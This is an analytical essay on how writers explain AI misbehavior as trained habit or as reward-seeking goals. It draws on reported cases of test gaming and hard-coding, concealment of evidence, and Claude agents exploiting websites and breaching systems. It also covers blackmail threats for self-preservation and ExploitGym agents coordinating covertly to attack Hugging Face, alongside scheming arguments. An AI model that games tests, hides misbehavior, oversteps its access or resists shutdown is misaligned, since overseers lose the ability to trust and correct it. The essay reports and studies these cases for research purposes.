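| Motive | No visible tests | Tests don't count | Reward without the task | Nobody checks | Grader prefers failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit set off by visible tests | Doesn't hard-code | Hard-codes | Ignores the offer and hard-codes | Hard-codes | Hard-codes until new training weakens the habit |
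| Wish that tests pass | Hard-codes only if it can guess hidden tests | Hard-codes | Ignores the offer and hard-codes | Hard-codes | Hard-codes |
| Wish to look successful to whoever checks | Makes unfinished code look finished | Hard-codes if the checker will see the test results | Refuses if the developers would see a failure | Has no reason to hard-code | Depends on whether the grader is the only checker |
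| Wish for reward | Does whatever it guesses will score well | Stops, and looks for what does count | Takes the reward | Has no reason to hard-code | Makes the tests fail |
| Wish that the developers keep and deploy it | Does what it thinks they want from a deployed model | Hard-codes only if this helps its chances | Refuses if accepting would hurt its chances | Has no reason to hard-code | Makes the tests fail only if the score affects deployment |

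Telling the model that the tests don't count distinguishes a wish for reward from a habit of hard-coding answers, but not that habit from a wish that tests pass. To distinguish those two, the developers could draw new test inputs at random on every run, so that hard-coding stops working. A model with only the habit would still write out its useless list of answers, while a model that wants the tests to pass would look for another way, such as editing the tests.

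Offering a model reward without the task puts reward and task in direct conflict, as Turner's test does. Only a reward-seeker that trusts the offer is sure to accept. A refusal could come from a model with any of the other four motives, or from a reward-seeker that doesn't trust the offer.

The fourth situation is the hardest to set up, because a model may not act on its belief that nobody is checking. During training, a reward-seeker that stopped pursuing reward whenever it thought nobody was scoring it would sometimes be wrong and lose reward. This puts some pressure on it to act as though a grader were always present. Such a model would keep hard-coding when nobody was checking, just as a model acting from habit would. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* makes a related argument about schemers. Training that selects for scheming may also select for a belief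 that training is still going on, and a schemer that believed this might act as if aligned throughout its deployment.

A model might also hard-code answers because it wants to give users what they want and has wrongly learned that they want hard-coded answers. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that when such a model loses reward for honest work, training could change its belief about what people want without changing its aim. Unlike a reward-seeker, this model would stop hard-coding once the user convinced it that they wanted a general solution, even if passing the tests still earned the reward. If researchers tell a model both that the tests don't count and that the user dislikes hard-coding, they can't tell which motive it has, because it would stop in either case.

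A real model will probably have several of these motives at once. It might hard-code by habit on familiar tasks and work out what the grader wants on unfamiliar ones. Mallen's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, May 2026) describes the cheating of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly like fitness-seeking. If a model mostly seeks reward and trusts its developers, they might redirect it just by truthfully telling it what they now reward. Telling it this wouldn't change a habit, so they would have to retrain a model that cheats out of habit.

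### Are these motives only a way of talking?

One objection to the table is that a network contains parameters, not motives, so the table's five rows all describe the same thing. The best-known basis for this view is Daniel Dennett's philosophy. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett asks how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its moves. They could in principle trace its physical states or follow its program step by step, but even in 1971 the best programs were too complex for this. It works better to assume that the computer has certain information and goals, and then work out the most rational move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He argues that adopting it is a practical decision and doesn't require us to settle whether the computer really has beliefs and desires.

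Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide range of its behavior, and that the success of those predictions is the only way to confirm that it is one. He applies the strategy even to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* takes a similar view of AI, treating goals as a way to categorize patterns of behavior. It imagines a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one that looks least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system contains an explicit objective. But if the language model proposed vastly more plans, the system would be more likely to pick an absurd plan that happened to get an extreme score, such as having staff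 clean the operating room forever, than to become cunning at avoiding lawsuits. So finding something that looks like a goal inside a network may not tell us how the network will behave.

The rows of the table still differ, because they predict different behavior. If a model keeps hard-coding after learning that the tests don't count, calling it a reward-seeker predicted its behavior badly, and by Dennett's own standard we should prefer a description that predicts better. If two motives predicted the same behavior in every possible situation, Dennett could reasonably deny that there was any further fact about which one the model had, but agreement in training alone doesn't justify that denial.

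But we need to make the predictions before we see the behavior. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their definition of a motivation can fit any behavior, since we can always suppose that the model was motivated to do exactly what it did in each situation. That description is never wrong, but we can't use it to predict what the model will do in the next situation.

Dennett also thought that knowing what selection favors can help us attribute goals. If we found creatures on a distant planet and had reason to think natural selection had shaped them, we could work out which goals would best serve their survival and reproduction, and tentatively attribute those goals to them. This is a careful way to infer goals from selection, because Dennett would revise the attribution if its predictions failed. For a coding model, the same method suggests several goals that would have served equally well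 in training, so it gives us hypotheses to test but no reason to conclude that the model seeks reward.

### What might favor one motive over another

When several motives earn about the same reward, other factors must determine which one a model ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which the probability of a hypothesis depends on both the new evidence and how likely the hypothesis was beforehand. In this comparison, reward is the evidence, and everything else that makes a motive more or less likely is part of what they call the implicit prior.

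Pretraining, in which a language model learns to imitate a huge body of text, is probably the largest part of this prior today. Training can't strengthen an action the model never tries, and Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without ever trying some of the hacks that would have been rewarded. Their behavior stays closer to the pretrained model's. This could make the motives that developers intend more likely, especially if developers describe those motives prominently in documents the model learns from. The effect should weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning.

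The variety of training tasks matters too, since tracking the grader beats a set of separate habits only if the graders' faults vary enough. If 30,000 tasks used only three kinds of grader, each with its own fault, three habits would be enough, and training could reinforce each one thousands of times. If every task instead had a different fault, a habit learned on one would never earn reward again, while a general tendency to work out what the grader rewards could earn it on all 30,000. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn general patterns instead of memorizing each text. But they also think it quite plausible that real training uses few enough kinds of reward for a mix of separate habits to do almost as well as anything else. The number of kinds of grader a developer used is therefore some evidence about how likely the resulting model is to seek reward.

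Speed favors habits, because a model with a habit can act immediately, while a reward-seeker must work out what the grader wants. Carlsmith notes that a schemer must reason even more, because it must first conclude that scoring well serves its long-term goal. If these extra steps never change what the model does in training, they may disappear and leave a model that simply wants reward. A commenter on the behavioral selection model objected that if slowness matters because it lowers the reward, it belongs with the selection pressures, not the prior. The reply was that this is true in some cases, such as an explicit penalty on long answers, but that other limits on speed don't depend on reward. For instance, the number of layers in a network limits how many steps of reasoning it can do before it produces each word.

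Simplicity is often said to favor reward-seekers and schemers, because one general goal may take fewer parameters to store than a long list of habits. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, calls discussions of this topic "often problematically vague". The conclusion can depend on whether simplicity refers to the goal alone, since even a simple goal like "maximize paperclips" needs complex machinery to get from there to passing a unit test. Carlsmith also notes that models of every kind need detailed concepts such as honesty and reward, so a simpler goal saves a schemer few parameters. He guesses that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do is a disadvantage that substantially outweighs the saving.

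Another argument for expecting scheming is based on the number of possible goals. A model that seeks reward needs one fairly specific goal, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or increasing happiness. According to this argument, training will probably produce a schemer because far more possible schemers than reward seekers would do well in training.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replies with a parallel argument about addition. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible problems that add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 ways to assign answers to the remaining problems, and almost all of them get nearly every problem wrong. By the logic of counting, the network should have learned one of these, but it learned to add well enough to solve problems it had not seen.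 An inability to learn bad solutions does not explain this result, because other researchers deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data.

The parallel shows that we can learn little from counting possible goals unless we also know which ones networks tend to learn. Carlsmith had raised a similar doubt. He imagined, for illustration, that there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal of another kind. If each step of training can rule out half of the remaining candidates, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. He still gives scheming some weight because there are many routes to it, though he admits that this looser version of the argument is unprincipled.

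But the addition example doesn't show that scheming is unlikely either. The new problems followed the same rule as the training problems, so the network could solve them by learning that one rule. The motives in the table all fit the training data and lead to different behavior only in situations the data doesn't cover. The CoinRun agent's training data also fit more than one goal, and the agent learned to run right.

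These considerations all concern the motives an AI has when training ends. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Mallen and Shlegeris published their model, objected that it leaves out reflection. He expects reflection to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. Mallen has since agreed that the omission is important and that reflection might be the dominant influence.

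Reward-seeking may be especially unstable in this respect. For a model deployed without further training, "reward on the current episode" may no longer refer to anything. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that this could lead the model to reconsider what it is trying to do, with unpredictable results. If the model also has a slight interest in some long-term goal, Mallen thinks that goal may take over, because wanting reward now gives the model less reason to make sure it still wants reward later. One copy of a model could then pass the new goal to others through shared memory. Current models lose coherence over very long tasks, which limits this. But if an agent runs for weeks and keeps notes, a test at release may not identify the motive behind something it does a month later.

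## How do accounts of incidents slide from one explanation to the other?

People who write up an incident rarely have a test that could tell a trained habit from a wish for reward. They have a record of what the model did, and a developer may also know what the training rewarded. When they have to explain the incident in a sentence or two, they often slide from one explanation to the other.

### The boat that went in circles

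In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

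OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, attributes this behavior to a badly specified reward. That is a good selection explanation, because OpenAI knew the scoring rule and could watch what the agent did. But it also describes the behavior as "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals above other measures of success", which attributes a goal to the agent. "Prioritizing" implies that the agent weighed reward against something else, such as winning the race, and preferred reward. Only the designers had two measures of success in mind. As METR later pointed out, the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played.

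An account limited to the evidence would read, "The game gave points for hitting targets and none directly for progress around the course, so training strengthened a pattern of circling and hitting three targets, which scored higher than finishing the race." This keeps the cause, the behavior and the design mistake, but drops the claim about what the agent valued. To support that claim, OpenAI would have needed another experiment, such as training the agent with a signal showing which objects currently earned points, then checking whether it left the lagoon when the signal changed.

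DeepMind (2020) described the same incident without attributing a motive to the agent. It said that a shaping reward, which is extra reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn, "changed the optimal policy" to going in circles. The optimal policy is the one that earns the most reward on average. It depends on the game and its scoring and would be the same even if nobody had trained an agent, so DeepMind's sentence is neither a selection explanation nor a goal attribution. DeepMind also implied that someone had added the reward for hitting targets to help the agent learn, but according to OpenAI, that reward was the game's own score.

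The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has a field for whether a harm was an expected or unexpected outcome "from pursuing a goal". The entry for the boat has "Unintentional" in this field and lists AI as the main cause. The form doesn't specify whose goal, so a reader could easily assume it is the boat's.

### GPT-4o and the wish to please

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The next day, it began restoring the previous version of the model.

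OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" from users, which skewed the model toward supportive but disingenuous answers. This is a selection explanation in outline, and it includes no claim about what the model wanted.

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the button data had probably made things worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI was right to hedge these claims, because each change had looked beneficial by itself and it published no comparison isolating the effect of the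 buttons. Yet it also wrote, without hedging, that the model "aimed to please the user", which attributes a goal to the model that the evidence about reward signals doesn't establish.

Press coverage tended to explain ChatGPT's flattery as a goal of the model. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, wrote for Fortune about AI that is "all too eager to please", and eWeek described ChatGPT's "eagerness to please" alongside OpenAI's explanation about feedback. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". His evidence was that the flattery contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. This shows that the model's behavior differed from what OpenAI wanted, but a trained habit could produce the same departure from the Spec without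 any goal.

Goldman also reported a possible cause other than training by reward or reward seeking. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt used with the update, which told the model to "match the user's vibe". If the prompt was genuine, the model may have produced some of the flattery because it was following instructions. This fits OpenAI's report that an emergency change to the system prompt removed much of the problem before the company restored the older model.

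If a user plainly wanted harsh criticism, a model that aimed to please would give it, while a model with only a habit of flattery would keep praising. OpenAI's accounts don't include a test that distinguishes the two in this way.

### The goblin habit

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

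OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. So the behavior occurred in training and the reward favored it, as a selection explanation requires.

Reward seems to have started the habit, but imitation probably helped it spread. The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI had also used some of its models' outputs as examples to imitate in later training, and it found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's examples. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality after launch, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

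Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* uses the psychological word "obsession" in its headline, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes models that came to "fixate on creatures". But neither claims that the models wanted goblins, or that they mentioned goblins to win a grader's approval.

The evidence about motive is much the same for the goblins as for GPT-4o's flattery. In both cases, a reward signal favored a style of answer, and the model produced more of it. If anything, OpenAI traced the goblins to their reward more thoroughly. But people who flatter usually want something, so a motive for flattery comes to mind at once, while it is hard to think of one for comparing a software bug to a gremlin. A behavior's resemblance to something people do on purpose is weak evidence that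 a model has a goal, even though it makes one seem obvious.

### Cheating on METR's tests

METR had more evidence about its models than OpenAI published about GPT-4o, because it could question them and vary their instructions. In one task from its 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3's program searched the scoring system for the correct answer, which had already been computed, and returned it. The program also disabled a step needed to measure the running time. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no each time. METR concluded that models cheat because they "seem misaligned with the user's goals", not because they misunderstand what users want.

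This is a claim about the model's goals, but it mostly rules one out and doesn't specify what the model is pursuing instead. o3's answers make a simple misunderstanding unlikely in this task. They are consistent with a wish for reward, a wish to pass the test or a strong habit, since a model can have a habit that it describes as wrong. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was in line with what users wanted. METR also acknowledged that models may treat its tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

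In 20 attempts at one task with the original prompt, o3 planned to cheat 80% of the time. According to METR's figures, which MIRI reproduces, this rose to 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer likely intended. The difference is three attempts, so it could easily be chance, but the request clearly didn't stop the cheating. A model that mainly wanted to do what its user asked would probably have responded to the request. A model that cheats out of habit might still cheat, and so might one seeking a high score, so changing the instructions didn't show which explanation is right.

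How often o3 cheated also depended on the tasks. It cheated in 0.7% of runs across one large set and in every run of one task from another set. METR suggested that o3 might have cheated more in the second set because it could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to consider bypassing it. If so, the cheating rate on one set of tasks is a poor measure of how strongly a model seeks reward.

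A year later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a task takes a human expert when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

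METR claimed less in 2026 than it did in 2025. It defined cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as expected. A reader can apply this definition without knowing what the model wanted or how OpenAI trained it. METR referred to "undesirable propensities", or dispositions, and noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. It offered neither a selection explanation nor a goal attribution in this part of its account.

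One of those propensities was concealing misbehavior. METR based this on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI had shared. Its specific example, the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence, came from OpenAI's incidents. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* presents the concealment as part of the software tests, in which the model exploited bugs, extracted solutions "and then tried to cover its tracks". This joins separate pieces of evidence into one sequence of actions, which makes a single plan behind them seem more likely than it does in METR's summary.

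### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions Claude took on the live internet. Some involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, and reached data that required a token or a fee. It also used URL shorteners to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

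A Korean summary posted on a forum for AI developers, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports that Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't finish a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The term describes a tendency but doesn't explain where it came from or what, if anything, Claude was pursuing. Anthropic also thinks it could have avoided some of the failures by stating more clearly which sites and actions were in scope, so unclear instructions may have been part of the cause.

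The Engadget headline *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) suggests that access was the agents' aim. Their tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data, and Anthropic described the workarounds as ways to complete them. "Break into" fairly describes running commands through a software flaw, though not submitting a form, but "tried to break into" suggests a different goal from the one Anthropic described.

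Journalists also attribute goals that make a model sound less alarming. In July 2026 Anthropic reported more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios wrote in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that the models seemed "focused on completing their assigned evaluations rather than pursuing independent goals". There was some evidence for this, because one model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised a company's application, but stopped its attack when it realized that it was in an account unconnected to the exercise. A model that was pursuing the exercise would have a reason to stop there, but a model that didn't want to harm outsiders would too, although that explanation fits less well with what it had already done.

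Anthropic's wording for those incidents changed within weeks. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them partly to "motivated reasoning", because the models may have interpreted evidence of a real internet connection in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic called the same problem "biased reasoning". This is a weaker description, because it implies only that the models' mistakes tended in one direction, not that something the models wanted distorted their reading of the evidence.

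### How the slide happens

Some of the words people use for training also describe motives. An incentive, for example, normally influences people through what they expect to gain. METR's human testers knew that money depended on their scores, and METR is aware of only one who cheated in the way the models did. When OpenAI attributes the goblins to "many small incentives", the word refers to rewards that changed the model's parameters whether or not the model expected them.

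"Optimizes for" is ambiguous in a similar way. A training algorithm optimizes a model for thumbs-up ratings by adjusting its parameters. People shorten this to "the model optimizes for thumbs-up", which sounds as if the model chooses its words to get those ratings. "Learned to maximize the score" can mean that training produced a policy whose actions score highly, or that the policy works out what will score highly and does it. The hard-coding policy with one parameter fits the first meaning, but only the note-following policy fits the second.

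Even a developer can use the word "selection" loosely. In August, Anthropic wrote that cybersecurity evaluations "create selection pressure towards persistence and creativity". An evaluation doesn't update the model, so it can't strengthen persistence unless the results later influence training or the choice of which model to release. Anthropic may have meant that persistent attempts do better on such tests, or that a rare behavior is likely to appear somewhere in thousands of runs. Both are plausible, but neither is the kind of selection that explains how a model acquired a disposition.

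People can also attribute the designer's objective to the model. In their essay on the boat, Clark and Amodei wrote that designers must specify goals so that AI agents cannot misinterpret them. This treats the reward function as an instruction that the agent misunderstood, but the boat was only updated during training and never received an instruction. Adler reasoned similarly about GPT-4o. OpenAI had a goal for the model, the model didn't behave accordingly, and he inferred that it must have a different goal. The CoinRun agent ran past the only thing that earned it reward, which shows that an agent's goals can't be safely inferred from its rewards.

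A successful fix can seem to confirm a motive. Early in 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Going back to an earlier checkpoint could remove either a wish for the reviewer's approval or a habit of writing such notes, so the fix doesn't show which one the model had. The notes on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer look more like a habit, though a model that wanted approval and suspected an unseen reviewer might write them too.

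The hard-coding example makes this exact. After four updates the policy hard-coded 86% of the time. Suppose the developers repair the grader so that hard-coded answers earn 0 and honest attempts still earn 0.4 on average. The expected update becomes

learning rate × p(1 − p) × (0 − 0.4)

With the same learning rate of 10, the next four updates lower p to about 0.80, 0.68, 0.46 and 0.24. The fix works even though this policy was not seeking reward. The note-following policy would have changed its behavior as soon as a note described the repair, before any update. A model's behavior after it learns about a change but before it is retrained is therefore better evidence of its motive than whether retraining works.

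Retraining may also leave the disposition in place and change only where it appears. Adler warned that developers who train a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". METR made the same point about penalizing models whenever a monitor catches them cheating, because this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR would prefer that developers use the monitor to find faults in the scoring and fix them.

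Accounts also slide the other way, from an apparent motive to a training cause that nobody has traced. On one of METR's programming tasks, models often wrote code to read the answers, as if they had access to them. There were no answers to read, so METR wasn't sure that this was cheating. It counted the attempts as reward hacking because the behavior "might have been instilled in the model by reward hacking in training". METR was open about this choice, but anyone who used those attempts as evidence that training had rewarded cheating would be arguing in a circle.

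The cause of misbehavior may be something other than reward. Claude models threatened blackmail in tests, apparently to preserve themselves. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now believes the behavior originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself. The models would have learned it by imitating that text in pretraining, though a reader might have supposed that reinforcement learning had rewarded self-preservation.

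Anthropic handled the question better in August, when it suspected that faulty training environments had contributed to the July incidents. It presented this as a hypothesis and ran an experiment. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. They then put it in simulations based partly on recent incidents, including one involving the AI company Hugging Face. The model attacked simulated infrastructure, while the same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such behavior, but weaker evidence that it caused the July incidents. Anthropic says that cheating in training was not the sole cause.

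### When the shorthand is harmless

Engineers who write that an agent "wants" points usually know that they are simplifying, and the longer wording is tiresome. They can also appeal to Dennett's intentional stance, under which talk of goals is justified when it predicts behavior well.

Sliding from one explanation to the other does little harm when the reader would expect the same behavior and choose the same fix under either. Whether people believe the boat loved points or had a habit of circling, they would change the scoring and retrain it. It also matters little if a headline calls the goblin habit an obsession, because nobody will take precautions against the model scheming to mention goblins.

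Wording that implies a goal misleads people when they use it to predict what a model will do in a new situation. If GPT-4o aimed to please, for example, it might also hide its own mistakes when they would upset users, but we would have no reason to expect this if it merely had a habit of praising them. A developer who tested only for flattery would miss the concealment. Similarly, someone who reads that GPT-5.6 Sol "tried to cover its tracks" will expect it to hide other things. The evidence for that expectation is whatever METR and OpenAI saw it conceal, not its high rate of cheating.

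Avoiding all talk of motives can also make an account too vague. "Unintended model actions" could describe a typing error, and a developer has an interest in using such mild language. Anthropic's fuller description, that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, makes clear what was troubling about the behavior without claiming to know what Claude wanted.

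## What were the agents in the 2026 Hugging Face incident after, and what had training reinforced?

Accounts of AI misbehavior rarely include evidence about both a model's reasoning and what its training had rewarded. Both kinds of evidence exist for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but they come from two investigations that disagree about the agents' goals.

### What happened

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it were taking part in an OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each task names a vulnerability in a program, and the agent must use that vulnerability to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI told the agents to use only the named vulnerability and said it would count any other approach as a failure.

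Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. Some of their tasks were unintentionally impossible because the vulnerability named in the task could not lead to the flag. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that the agents obtained production credentials and limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack ended on July 13. An internal research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

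### The reasons agents gave

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. To find out why agents joined the attack, they had AI systems label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour on July 11. An agent could receive several labels.

Of the 100 agents, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Sixty-six wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, 44 were exploring opportunistically, and 21 wanted to help other agents. When the labeling system assigned each agent one main motive, it was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

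It makes sense that agents were interested in the scorer, because many were already confident that their task was impossible, and there might still have been a way to make the scorer accept an answer. The split between 60% and 30% is less certain, since a record of an earlier attempt could reveal either a solution or how the scorer worked. METR thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

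None of the labels refers to reward, and the agents received no reward because ExploitGym was a test. An agent might have wanted to understand the scorer because it wanted reward and treated the score as a sign of it, because it wanted its task marked as passed, or because it had a habit of trying until something worked.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, produced the labels, and METR did not have time to check them carefully. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and METR couldn't rule out that the model was being deceptive. The sample is also limited because over 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined the attack, and those that joined at its peak may have had different reasons from those that started it. A model's chain of thought also may not show what caused its actions.

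### What training had rewarded

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI investigated this itself by using AI to review the reasoning and outputs from earlier training runs.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to set a post on a practice social media site to a particular time, but the site had no option for this. The agent searched its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time, which also earned a reward. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Unauthorized probing of the surrounding systems rose during part of one of those runs.

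Selection explains the cheating and probing well, because both occurred in training and earned reward. But part of the rise may be due to growing competence, and OpenAI's discussion of alignment lessons does not include a comparison model trained without the faulty rewards.

The evidence about communication is weaker. OpenAI trains its models to hand parts of a job to subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It believes a tendency to improvise other channels grew out of this training and was then reinforced by reward. But in the run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat, and only the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. If reward had strengthened a general habit of contacting other agents, the overall rate should have risen too. The figures fit better with training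 having changed how agents used the channels they had.

The research model may also have learned to use message boards from one that agents started during training. In May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the internal service asking others to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and began adding their own. OpenAI says the research model was in training while this board existed. OpenAI would need to change how it teaches collaboration if the habit came from the official tool, or remove the affected training or retrain the model if it came from the board.

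OpenAI's evidence for persistence comes mostly from the evaluation, where models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

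These figures show when agents went astray, but not that reward had made them persistent. The effect of longer reasoning also doesn't mean that agents became more determined as they worked, because even a constant risk adds up over time. An agent with a constant 1% chance of straying in each hour would have about a 10% chance of having strayed after ten hours and nearly 40% after fifty.

### OpenAI's two uses of "goal"

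OpenAI's technical report also says what the agents were after, though less consistently. In the introduction, OpenAI writes that the agents attacked Hugging Face "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks", but in the alignment section it lists messages that caused models "to deviate from their goal" among the causes of the incident. The attack can't have both served the agents' goal and departed from it unless "goal" has two meanings. In the introduction, OpenAI attributes a goal to the agents, while in the alignment section "goal" seems to mean the task OpenAI had assigned.

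OpenAI kept the more favorable description in a later summary, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which attributes the intrusion to models using misaligned strategies "to solve hard tasks". This implies that the agents had an acceptable aim but chose bad means. METR's evidence suggests a less acceptable aim, because many agents had concluded that their tasks were unsolvable and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

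The two descriptions lead to different predictions. Suppose OpenAI had let agents report that a task was impossible, but still counted the task as failed. An agent that wanted a pass would have kept looking for one after making its report, while an agent that only wanted to solve solvable tasks would have had no reason to continue.

OpenAI's use of "reward hacking" also blurs the difference between training and testing. OpenAI defines the term as finding an unintended way to an outcome that earns reward, then applies it to the agents' behavior in ExploitGym, a test where they could earn a score but no reward. Even if reward had strengthened the cheating during training, that wouldn't show that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get reward.

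### The check that OpenAI was not running

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the correct flag for any task. According to METR, they could have submitted these flags and received a perfect score. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would check a record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running this check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked.

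The agents' belief about the scorer changed what they did, just as the notes changed what the note-following policy did. A simple habit of submitting any correct answer doesn't explain this. OpenAI's training had rewarded an agent for copying an answer it wasn't meant to see, so an agent acting only on that habit should have submitted the flag at once.

Reward-seeking depends on what a model believes about its grader, so the agents' mistake doesn't count against it. Under the broad definition used by Højmark and colleagues, which covers evaluation graders, the agents showed some degree of reward-seeking. But the same behavior fits an agent that wanted its task marked as passed and cared nothing about training, because that agent would also have tried to satisfy the scorer it believed was grading it.

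A habit of persistence could explain why the agents kept working for days, but not why they rejected a correct flag. To explain that too, the habit would have to depend on what the agents expected the scorer to accept, and it would then be hard to distinguish from a desire to pass.

Investigators could have tested this by telling agents that nobody would check how they got the flag. If the agents had then submitted the flag and left Hugging Face alone, that would have shown that the original agents attacked because they believed someone would check. METR could not run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

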